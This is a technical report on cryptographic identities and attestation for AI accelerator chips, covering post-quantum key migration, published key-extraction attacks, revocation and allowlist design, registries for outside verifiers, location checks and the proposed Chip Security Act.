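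CA keys should be replaced first, because someone who can forge a CA's signatures can create valid identities for any number of fake chips. Browser makers appear to reason similarly. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), Chrome will stop trusting CAs that use the P-256 curve but will continue to accept P-256 certificates for individual websites, where a broken key affects only the sites named in the certificate.

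Chips that have only an elliptic-curve IDevID, such as those with Caliptra 1.0, can't get an ML-DSA identity through ordinary certificate renewal, because the new certificate would contain the same elliptic-curve public key. Signing that certificate with ML-DSA would stop an attacker from forging the CA's signature, but not the chip's own signatures.

Many TPMs have the same limitation. Garrett says most that are more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. But he puts the cost of extracting a key from a TPM at a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, replacing the TPM's key with a stronger one stored on a disk would make the device less secure. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved can make that comparison yet, because those organizations have not said whether P-256 is affected or what an attack would cost.

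### Vouching for a new key in time

An older chip could still use its P-384 identity key to sign a certificate for a new ML-DSA key, as long as P-384 signatures remain hard to forge. The chip would need firmware that can run ML-DSA and enough memory for the algorithm's large keys and signatures.

The operator could use the same kind of signed envelope as for an LDevID, containing the ML-DSA public key and signed with the chip's elliptic-curve attestation key. The operator's CA then certifies the new key with an ML-DSA signature, and from then on verifiers use only the ML-DSA chain.

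The operator has to finish this before the old algorithm fails, and can't count on a warning because an attacker who breaks it may keep the method secret. After the algorithm fails, a forger could produce an envelope that appears to be years old, so a saved envelope would prove nothing by itself. The CA's certificate would remain good evidence because the CA signed it with ML-DSA. Enrolling chips over a direct cable, in a room the operator controls, makes the result depend less on the P-384 signature.

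Even if someone later computed the chip's elliptic-curve private key from its public key, the new key could remain safe, because a private key does not reveal the CDI it was derived from.

The new key would still be less stable than an IDevID. Nobody can add ML-DSA to the ROM of a finished chip, so the algorithm has to run in updatable firmware, whose CDI changes with each update. The vendor could put ML-DSA in the first mutable code and avoid changing that code again. Otherwise, the operator would have to re-enroll the chip after every update that changed the CDI. Once P-384 had been broken, the operator could do this safely only with the chip in its physical control.

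The chip could instead generate the ML-DSA key once and store it encrypted under a secret that survives updates. This is risky if the ROM checks firmware with elliptic-curve signatures alone, because an attacker who could forge those signatures could install malicious firmware, which might then decrypt the stored key. Malicious firmware could not obtain a key derived from the original firmware's measurement, because it would get a different CDI.

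A vendor that can compute its chips' keys, as AMD apparently can, might not need the old signature. If new firmware derived an ML-DSA key from the same chip secret, the vendor could calculate the matching public key and certify it. This would be an advantage of retaining the chip secrets, though anyone who stole them could derive the new keys too.

To enroll a million older chips in 90 days, an operator would have to process about 11,000 a day, or one every eight seconds. Signing at that rate is easy, but installing the firmware and restarting the machines would take more planning. Spare cards in a warehouse would need to be enrolled too. If a spare is first powered up after P-384 is broken, a remote verifier can't trust it, because anyone with the attack could forge the only signature it can offer.

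## Finding and revoking stolen or copied identities

The damage from a stolen key depends mainly on how many chips rely on it. The table assumes a vendor that has certified ten million chips of one design through 20 issuing CAs:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | Chips to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's alias key | Sign attestations as that chip running that firmware | One, until new firmware fixes the leak |
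| One chip's UDS | Derive the chip's IDevID and alias keys, and claim to run any firmware | One, permanently, unless its owner relies on an LDevID with field entropy |
| A secret shared by the whole design | With Caliptra's obfuscation key, turn stolen seeds into UDS values; with its HMAC key, authenticate requests for false chips | Up to ten million, depending on which seeds leaked and when |
| An issuing CA's key | Certify any number of false chips | 500,000, until someone checks them against the vendor's records |
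| The root key | Create new CAs for any product | All ten million, and the vendor's other products |

An attacker who copies one chip's key can use it to impersonate that chip on any number of computers at once. A verifier that checks only whether a chip is genuine, and not which chip it is, would accept them all.

### Keys taken from AMD processors

Researchers have extracted attestation secrets from AMD's server processors several times. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, obtained the private keys of three EPYC processors and used them to make signatures that verified against AMD's certificates. Those keys never changed, so new firmware could fix the flaw but not replace a stolen key.

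AMD's later VCEK changes with the firmware version, but Buhren, Jacob and colleagues warned in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) that anyone who extracts the chip's secret seed can still derive every version of the key. Their attack required physical access to a suitable AMD processor, but it didn't have to be the one the victim was using.

On Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP, an attacker can recover the seed using software alone. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this by combining a known flaw in firmware loading with missing write protection on the fuses. Someone with the seed can forge an attestation for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't protect a verifier. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to install old firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with that much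 control.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the loading flaw as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware, but it does not mention the seed. Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction separately, and AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the older flaw. That reply does not address an attacker who reinstalls the old firmware, extracts the seed, and then forges reports for the newest version. A previous owner could have done this before selling the machine.

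Like DICE, the VCEK hides a root secret from later firmware, but it uses the firmware's version number instead of a hash of the code. Shen and Qin suggest that a DICE-like hash would block one of their two methods, because malicious firmware would get the wrong key. It would probably not block the other, which recovers the seed itself. AMD deliberately lets updated processors attest under an earlier version, and the change would prevent this. Caliptra locks its seed's fuses after writing them, which should prevent the kind of write that Milan allowed.

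### Keys read through server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published several attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand equipment. They recovered the key that certifies attestation keys on Intel servers whose status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign reports with any contents. On AMD servers, they recovered keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key.

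Chuang and colleagues also got a server to present an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as its own. Revocation is a poor remedy for this relay problem, because revoking the GPU's certificate would disable a genuine GPU whose key nobody had stolen.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. WireTap, a related attack on older memory, took less than 45 minutes. Intel cannot fix either problem with a processor microcode update.

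Intel and AMD both say such physical attacks are outside the scope of their protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

The researchers had built a bot that made fake attestations with a stolen Intel key, and Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the forgeries. It told verifiers to use a list downloaded after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, twelve days after the public disclosure. A sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older list and continued to accept the forgeries.

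Intel's scheme is not DICE. Caliptra should resist this method because its private keys stay in a vault inside the chip and do not pass through the server's memory. However, CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes attackers who open the chip's package, although it includes power analysis and deliberate electrical faults.

Some newer attacks forge attestations without an obvious key theft. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made an Intel server lose some memory writes, switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, and forged its reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described Mior, an attack on SEV-SNP that also makes forged reports possible. If an attacker can make a genuine processor sign false reports, replacing its key does not help, because the processor will sign them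 with the new key too.

### Keys that many devices share

A 2026 case resembles the theft of Caliptra's obfuscation key. In March, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Gemini Lake, an Intel platform for inexpensive computers. According to Intel (2026), this key decrypts each device's unique SGX key. A thief would still need a device's encrypted key, just as someone with Caliptra's obfuscation key would still need a chip's seed.

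Intel replied that the researcher had relied on flaws it had already addressed, some dating from 2017, and on a machine without the recommended settings. It said the issue was limited to Gemini Lake and its refreshed version. Intel planned to have its attestation service refer to a security advisory for the affected processors, so that verifiers could decide whether to keep accepting them.

Older Android phones shared an attestation key with the rest of their batch. People have extracted such keys, circulated them online, and used them to make modified phones pass apps' security checks. Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates that an app's server can check, but revoking a shared key also shuts out the legitimate phones in that batch.

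None of these thefts involved a DICE chip. Hristozov and colleagues did attack a Bluetooth microcontroller that used DICE, but they copied the key for one version of its firmware, not the UDS.

### What auditors found in Caliptra

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra before its first release. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 person-days of testing in August and September 2023. The reviewers examined the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware, and looked at the circuit design only where necessary.

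They found a high-risk flaw in how the ROM checked firmware. A malicious component elsewhere on the chip could interfere with the hashing hardware, so that the ROM verified a clean image but loaded a malicious one. If the ROM also measured the clean image, the malicious firmware would have received the clean firmware's alias key.

The auditors found several flaws in the DPE, the service that signs for the rest of the chip. Operations by one user could change the measurements reported for another, and differences in response time could reveal the secret handles that users present to the service. None of the key findings gave an attacker the UDS. The developers had fixed every reported flaw by October 13, and NCC Group confirmed the fixes.

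Kisliakov and colleagues were more critical of Caliptra's defenses against glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip an instruction or misread a value. The defenses were all in software and covered only part of the ROM, and the auditors considered fast hardware sensors more effective. They also did not have time to check all of the several hundred passages of code that bypass the memory-safety rules of Rust, the programming language Caliptra uses.

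Caliptra 2.0, released in July 2025, added ML-DSA, seed generation by the ROM and the HMAC on certificate requests. The 2023 audit did not assess the security of these additions.

### Signs of a copied identity

Researchers who carry out a theft may report it to the vendor, as happened with Intel, but criminals will not, so vendors and operators also have to look for contradictions in their records.

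One sign of a stolen or copied identity is that it appears in two places at nearly the same time. Suppose data centers in Dublin and Singapore receive fresh signatures from the same key within a minute. Either someone has copied the key, or one site is relaying questions to the other. If the sites belong to different companies, nobody will notice unless the companies share their records or the vendor compares them. A chip that appears in Dublin in March and Singapore in May is much less suspicious, because operators move and sell machines.

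A certificate that matches no production record suggests that someone has stolen a CA key or got a forged request past the CA. The vendor should compare public keys as well as names, since a forger can put a real chip's name on a certificate for the forger's own key. This check does not detect a copied UDS, because the thief can use the chip's genuine certificate.

Impossible changes in a chip's attestations can also be a sign that its identity was stolen or copied. The minimum security version in a Caliptra chip's fuses can only rise, and the AliasFMC certificate includes it. If attestations give a minimum of 7 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, at least one of them did not come from a properly working chip with that identity. A production chip that appears to return to the manufacturing state is equally suspicious, and so is a new attestation from a chip that the vendor has recorded as scrapped.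 However, a return from firmware version 9 to version 8 is normal if the minimum allows both. Verifiers have to keep old attestations to detect these changes.

A careful thief can avoid all of these signs by copying a chip's UDS, destroying the chip, and running an imitation from the same network with the same firmware version. Only one device would then be using the identity, its certificate would match the vendor's records, and its history would have no gaps. Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an attestation from a garage looks the same as one from a large data center.

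An operator that suspects a copy therefore has to inspect the machine. If the real chip is there and has unused fuse slots, the operator can shut out the copy by giving the chip a new LDevID and repeating the protected enrollment.

### Revocation lists, status checks and allowlists

Once the vendor or operator knows which identity is stolen, verifiers need a way to reject it. They can check a list of revoked certificates, ask a server whether each certificate is still valid, or accept only keys on their own list.

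| Method | Does it stop a false chip that nobody has reported? | What happens if the network fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | No | The saved list works until it expires |
| Online status check | Only if the server checks the CA's issuance records | The verifier must reject the chip or take a risk |
| Allowlist | Yes, unless the false chip uses a copy of an accepted key | The list keeps working |

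**Revocation lists** suit verifiers with poor connections, but an old list misses recent thefts. A verifier should therefore reject an expired list, and after news of a theft, download a new one before the old one expires. AMD publishes a revocation list for its processors, and Asad and colleagues advise every verifier to check it. If someone stole a Milan chip's seed, AMD would have to revoke the chip's certificates for all firmware versions and stop issuing new ones.

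**Online status checks** normally use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends a certificate's serial number to a server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run such a server for IDevID certificates and put its address in each certificate.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes how this works for GPUs. The verification result gives the status of the certificate chain and the reason for any revocation. It also shows whether the server's answer contains the random number the verifier sent, a check that prevents an attacker from replaying an old "good" answer. NVIDIA's software adds a warning if the reason for revocation is a hold. A vendor could use a hold when it suspects a theft but hasn't confirmed it.

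Because of the random number, the server must sign a new answer for every check. Checking ten million chips once a day would take about 116 signatures a second, several times the peak load in the factory example. The vendor would also see which operators ask about which chips. Some operators will dislike that, although it could help the vendor notice when one identity is used in two places.

A status server can also help after someone steals a CA key, if it answers "good" only for certificates that the CA recorded issuing. A forger might try to get around this by copying a real certificate's serial number. But Caliptra derives each serial number from a hash of the certificate's public key, so a verifier can recompute the number and reject the certificate if the two numbers differ.

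**Allowlists** reject unknown chips by default. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects have responded to TEE.fail by accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. Intel has published a similar mechanism, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, resetting the processor's identity invalidates the old statements, so forgeries under the old identity fail, but the tools for this were not yet available.

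Caliptra owners need an allowlist more than most because there is no general status service for LDevID certificates. CHIPS Alliance tells owners either to keep a list of accepted LDevID certificates or to revoke one of the CAs above them. The list is much more precise, because revoking an issuing CA to stop one stolen LDevID would reject 500,000 chips in the earlier example. The vendor could instead revoke that chip's IDevID certificate, but the owner would have to persuade it to.

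An operator that followed the enrollment procedure already has a list of its chips' LDevID public keys, so it can delete the stolen key at once without the vendor's help. If it also issued its own certificate for that key, it should revoke the certificate, because anyone who checks the operator's CA but not its list would otherwise still accept the key.

### How large the lists become

Caliptra's certificate serial numbers are 20 bytes long. In the standard format for revocation lists, an entry with such a number, a revocation date and the necessary encoding takes 39 bytes. If a vendor revoked 1 percent of ten million chips, the list would have 100,000 entries:

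`100,000 × 39 bytes = 3.9 million bytes, or about 4 MB`

A Caliptra 2 chip has separate certificates for ECDSA and ML-DSA, so revoking both doubles the total to about 8 MB. Recording the reason for each revocation adds 14 bytes per entry. If 20 issuing CAs each publish their own list, a verifier that needs only one list downloads about 200 KB per algorithm.

A server can handle lists of these sizes, but they could burden a small management controller that checks other parts of the machine, or a vendor with very many verifiers. A million daily downloads of the 4 MB list would total about 4 TB. The vendor can reduce this by publishing only the changes between full lists. If it revoked 100 certificates a day, the daily update would be about 4 KB plus a signature.

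However, the full list would never get shorter. A CA normally drops a revoked certificate from its list after the certificate expires, but Caliptra's IDevID certificates have no defined expiry date. The vendor has to keep each entry as long as anyone might accept the stolen identity, even if the real chip was scrapped years ago.

An allowlist grows with the size of the fleet rather than the number of thefts. If the list stores a 32-byte hash of each LDevID public key, an operator with 100,000 chips needs 3.2 MB. A list of all ten million chips would take 320 MB, about 80 times the size of the 4 MB revocation list, but few operators would need one that large.

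## Issuing verifiable identities to millions of AI chips

Revocation lists and allowlists are useful only for chips that have a key to list. Some AI chips in service have one, with a certificate chain that an outsider can check. For many others, there is little or no public evidence that they do.

### What NVIDIA's hardware carries

NVIDIA builds a unique key into the fuses of every GPU in its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which it has sold in volume since 2023. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that a root of trust on the die uses this key to establish the GPU's identity. The GPU also starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

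Many of the public details come from outside researchers. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted the traffic between an H100, a Hopper GPU, and NVIDIA's driver and attestation software, and compared it with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They found a chain of five certificates: root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. The driver supplies the first three, and the GPU supplies the last two. Because someone could tamper with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

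The provisioner CA appears to be equivalent to a factory's issuing CA. As in DICE, the GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, and signs that key's certificate with its permanent identity key.

Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, because NVIDIA assigns it to one in a talk and to another in its patents. They consider the discrepancy unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A regulator would care more about who generates the fused key and whether anyone keeps a copy. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain this, so it is unclear from their account whether the key comes from the chip itself or from factory equipment.

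Other parts on NVIDIA's boards have their own identities. BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processors, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes its six certificates. The card stores the first four the same way the ConnectX-9 adapter does and creates the last two each time it starts. One of those two contains a hash of the hardware configuration and first mutable code, and the other contains a hash of the runtime firmware.

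BlueField-3 follows an early Trusted Computing Group draft, so it puts its firmware hashes under the code now assigned to TcbInfo. A verifier written only for the current format could misread them.

Many NVIDIA boards also have an external root of trust, a small security chip that checks firmware before the main chip starts. NVIDIA gives each of these chips a certificate issued under an NVIDIA root and does not support certificates from anyone else (NVIDIA, 2026). The BlueField-3 network card has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, so a regulator could install its own certificate there but not on the security chip.

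### Older GPUs and other makers' accelerators

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with Hopper. Intel's attestation software for NVIDIA GPUs lists only Hopper and Blackwell models, which excludes Hopper's predecessor, the A100 (Intel, 2026). One version stops with an error if the machine contains any unsupported GPU. Sales of the A100 fell in 2023, but many A100s are probably still running because AI hardware generally lasts several years. Their owners can report serial numbers, but this software can't check those numbers against a key.

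AMD's VCEK identifies a server processor. An AMD Instinct accelerator in the same server is a separate chip and needs its own key. Google long used its TPU accelerators only in its own data centers, so no buyer needed a public certificate chain. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expects Google to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, from 2026, and those customers would need one.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the Caliptra project together, but a company's support for the design does not show that a particular accelerator contains it. A buyer or regulator should ask the maker of each model for a published root key, a way to get a fresh signature from the accelerator itself, and an account of where the accelerator's secret comes from. Until AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei provides these for a given chip, a regulator should treat it as unknown whether the chip has a verifiable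 identity.

### How many chips need an identity

The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing power. Its headline totals are in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, so one new chip can count as two or more. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a total of 15 million as of January 2026.

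Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales for the last quarter of 2025 of 2.96 million H100-equivalents for NVIDIA, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, or about 4.5 million in total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, quarterly sales would reach roughly 9 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026.

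Converting these figures into chips requires an assumption about the average chip. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. The estimate below uses that ratio for 2026 and a slightly lower one for 2025:

| | Last quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold | 4.5 million | 9 million |
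| Assumed H100-equivalents per chip | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chips sold in the quarter | 2.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Chips a year at that rate | 9 million | 14 million |

The total number sold is harder to estimate. Most chips sold before 2025 had about the power of an H100 or less, so the 15 million H100-equivalents probably represent 10 to 15 million chips. The first nine months of 2026 would add nine or ten million more. A scheme for every AI chip would therefore have to include 20 to 25 million existing chips as well as new ones.

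### The identities in one server

A server with eight GPUs can have 20 or more identities. The server that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s and two AMD processors. A similar machine might contain:

| Component | Number | Root that certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | NVIDIA |
| Main processor | 2 | AMD or Intel |
| Network adapter | 8 | NVIDIA or another maker |
| BlueField card | 1 | NVIDIA |
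| TPM | 1 | TPM maker |

That makes 20 identities, not counting external roots of trust or the switches that connect the GPUs. The number of identities also differs from the number of dies. A B200 GPU combines two large dies in one package, but Intel's sample attestation results give one identifier per GPU.

A verifier can collect evidence from all these parts, but that does not prove they are in the same machine. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs at once and combines it with evidence from the main processor. In the sample results, both GPUs sign the same random number, which shows that both keys were used in the same check. An operator could still have forwarded the number to a GPU in another building. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of forwarding to make a server present another computer's NVIDIA attestation.

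A GPU's driver, running inside a protected virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU's firmware, and the two encrypt their traffic with keys derived from it. Someone who taps the wires between them can't read the data. The connection is temporary because the GPU destroys the keys when it resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

When eight Hopper GPUs are assigned to one virtual machine, they don't encrypt the traffic between them, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

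The board has an even weaker link to the GPU. Some H100 systems have an external root-of-trust chip that checks the GPU's early firmware. But other H100s run the same firmware, so the check doesn't show which GPU is on the board. The network card has its own certificate chain, and its signature shows nothing about the GPU next to it.

The server maker could bind the parts together by signing a list of their public keys, and the Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate can serve this purpose. Someone has to update the list after each repair. A data center with 12,500 of these servers has 250,000 listed parts, and replacing 3 percent of them a year would require about 20 updates a day. Even with a current list, the verifier needs an inspection or some other evidence that the listed parts are still together.

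### Four designs for an outside verifier

A regulator could rely on the vendor's root, have a second authority countersign keys at the factory, enroll chips where they are deployed, or use a registry of vendor-certified keys.

| Design | Who could forge an identity | Who could withhold one | Can installed chips join? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root | Vendor, or a thief with its CA key | Vendor | Yes, if they have a certified key | Which chips the regulator checks |
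| Factory countersignature | Vendor and authority together, or someone who deceives both | Either one | Only on the strength of old records | Production volume |
| Enrollment at deployment | Authority, or a thief with a chip's secret | Authority by refusing, operator by hiding chips | Yes, if they have a certified key | Owner, site and number of chips |
| Registry | Vendor, but the false entry stays on record | Vendor or registrar, by leaving chips out | Yes, if the vendor has their public keys | Production volume, and customers if it lists them |

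**Relying on the vendor's root** costs almost nothing because NVIDIA already runs the system, but it also lets NVIDIA prevent a check. Intel normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and returns no result if that service is down. Intel also offers a local verifier, but that verifier still gets the reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA. A government that distrusts NVIDIA, or the US government's power over it, would have little reason to accept this.

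The vendor's certificates do not need to name the customer, but a permanent identifier can still reveal information about one. Suppose two tenants of the same cloud each record the identifiers of 1,000 GPUs they have rented, and ten appear on both lists. If the cloud assigns GPUs at random, the tenants can estimate the size of its fleet:

`1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 GPUs`

A countersignature from a second authority would make it harder for the vendor to certify chips that don't exist. The second authority would keep its own HSM at the test site and sign each public key that the vendor certifies. Verifiers would then require both signatures. The authority would need its own safeguards against false requests, such as the die lists and sample checks that a careful vendor uses.

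Inspectors would probably cost more than signing equipment. If three test sites each needed ten inspectors to cover all shifts, at $150,000 a year per inspector, the total would be $4.5 million a year, or 45 cents per chip if spread over ten million chips. The risk of delay may matter more to the vendor, since an authority that refuses to sign can hold up sales.

The authority could put its certificate in a spare certificate slot on chips that have one. For chips that accept only NVIDIA's certificates, it could publish its signatures in a database. It could do the same for chips already sold, but it would then be vouching for the vendor's records rather than for production it had watched.

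**Enrollment at deployment** works much like an operator's own enrollment, except that the regulator runs the CA. An inspector connects to each server, checks the vendor's certificates and records the keys or issues new ones. At five minutes per eight-GPU server, a 100,000-GPU data center would take about 1,040 hours, and twenty million GPUs would take around 100 person-years, plus travel. A government could afford that. However, the inspector sees only the machines the operator presents. The regulator also learns the most about customers under this design, because a visit shows who has how many chips at which address.

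A registry could hold a hash of every public key the vendor has certified. However, the registrar might delete entries or show different lists to different people. One solution is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. The registrar publishes this final hash every day. To prove that a chip is on a list of 20 million, the registrar needs to send only 25 other hashes, or 800 bytes.

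With such proofs, the registry could stay confidential. A verifier could confirm one chip without seeing the rest, although the registrar and any auditors would still see the whole list. A public registry would let anyone, including competitors, count the entries and learn the vendor's production volume. If it also recorded sales, anyone who had once attested a chip could look up its key and follow the chip from owner to owner.

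A registry is the best first addition for a regulator that broadly trusts the vendor, because it is cheap, covers many installed chips, and makes false entries hard to erase. Rival governments have more reason to pay for countersignatures. A regulator that needs to know who has the chips also has to enroll the chips where they are deployed.

### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A valid signature shows that someone used a key the vendor certified as belonging to a genuine chip, but not where the chip is, who owns it or what it is doing.

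To estimate **location**, a verifier can send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

`maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2`

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a server in Singapore would get its reply no sooner than 17 milliseconds after sending a message. Passing the message through a relay only adds delay. A thief who copies the key can defeat the test by keeping the copy near the server.

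In practice, slow networks and the chip's signing time loosen the limit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and returns in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a small uncertainty about the signing time would reduce the accuracy.

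NVIDIA is starting to use location checks. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes the software as checking GPUs' identity and location.

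According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are at their authorized sites, and it covers more than 100,000 of them. That is about half a percent of all AI chips sold. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. It also plans on-site inspections, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

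**Ownership** isn't in the certificate either, so a registry will show a new owner only if someone reports the sale. The owner may also not be the user. A US rule in effect since November 19, 2026 requires a license for overseas data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. A chip's key can't show whether a data center complies, because that depends on who rents the chip. NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating GPUs to them, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

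The **workload** is also unknown. An H100's attestation report has 64 measurement records for items such as firmware and settings, and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. A GPU that trains a large AI model can produce the same report as one that renders films. Evidence from the main processor can identify which virtual machine started, but not everything that later ran inside it.

A missing reply is hard to interpret because the chip may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, broken or switched off. If 1 percent of 20 million registered chips were offline on a given day, the regulator would have 200,000 missing replies to explain.

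### Finding chips that nobody registered

A vendor could also make chips and leave them out of the registry. They would never appear in an attestation, and no check of the registered chips would reveal them. A regulator can look for them by comparing the registry with the factory's production:

`registered GPUs = good dies ÷ dies per GPU − GPUs scrapped before certification`

Suppose a foundry delivers 200,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies each, or 12 million dies. If 70 percent work and each GPU needs two, the vendor can assemble 4.2 million GPUs. If it scraps 3 percent after packaging, the registry should have about 4,074,000 new entries.

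The comparison is useful only if its numbers are accurate. If a regulator knew the number of wafers but could be wrong about the share of good dies by five percentage points, its count of good dies could be off by 600,000. That is enough for 300,000 hidden GPUs, or three data centers with 100,000 each. The regulator therefore needs the actual wafer sort results for every lot. It also needs to know how many good dies are still in storage.

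Memory deliveries provide a second check, because the stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a GPU come from other companies. A B200 uses eight stacks, so 4.2 million B200s need 33.6 million stacks. A vendor that wanted to hide chips would also have to hide its memory purchases or get the memory makers to help.

Public estimates are far too rough for this purpose. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two, so if it estimated ten million chips, the true number could be anywhere from about seven million to 14 million. The evidence can also be indirect. Epoch AI inferred its figure of roughly two million H200s, a Hopper model, partly from a US rule that capped exports to China at half of US sales and a news report that those exports could reach one million.

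Production counts also require cooperation from the country where the factory is. If Huawei's Chinese suppliers did not open their records, a registry could list every NVIDIA and AMD chip and still miss every Ascend chip. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a law that could put chip identities to use. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, as House and Senate leaders already had (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense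 bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not become law as of December 5.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be a signal that shows the chip's location, a statement from the company, or a site inspection, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Commerce could carry out the law without using chip keys. But without a key, a location signal could come from another device, and an inspector would have to rely on serial numbers and stickers.

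The quoted text covers only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already in its foreign owner's data center seems to be exempt until it moves. The text also calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, which favors the keys already in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs over a new system of factory countersignatures.

The act would not create a public registry; the closest it comes is the option of taking inventories at the approved site. Those inventories would serve as a registry of keys only if they recorded each chip's public key as well as its serial number, and if Commerce compared them with the vendors' production records.

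Supporters argue that the United States can't enforce its export rules if it can't track chips after they leave the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. At a Senate hearing on December 3, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

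Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. They also acknowledged that they would profit from the law, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. He says they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that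 tracking is impossible, although opponents could still argue that it is unreliable or costly.

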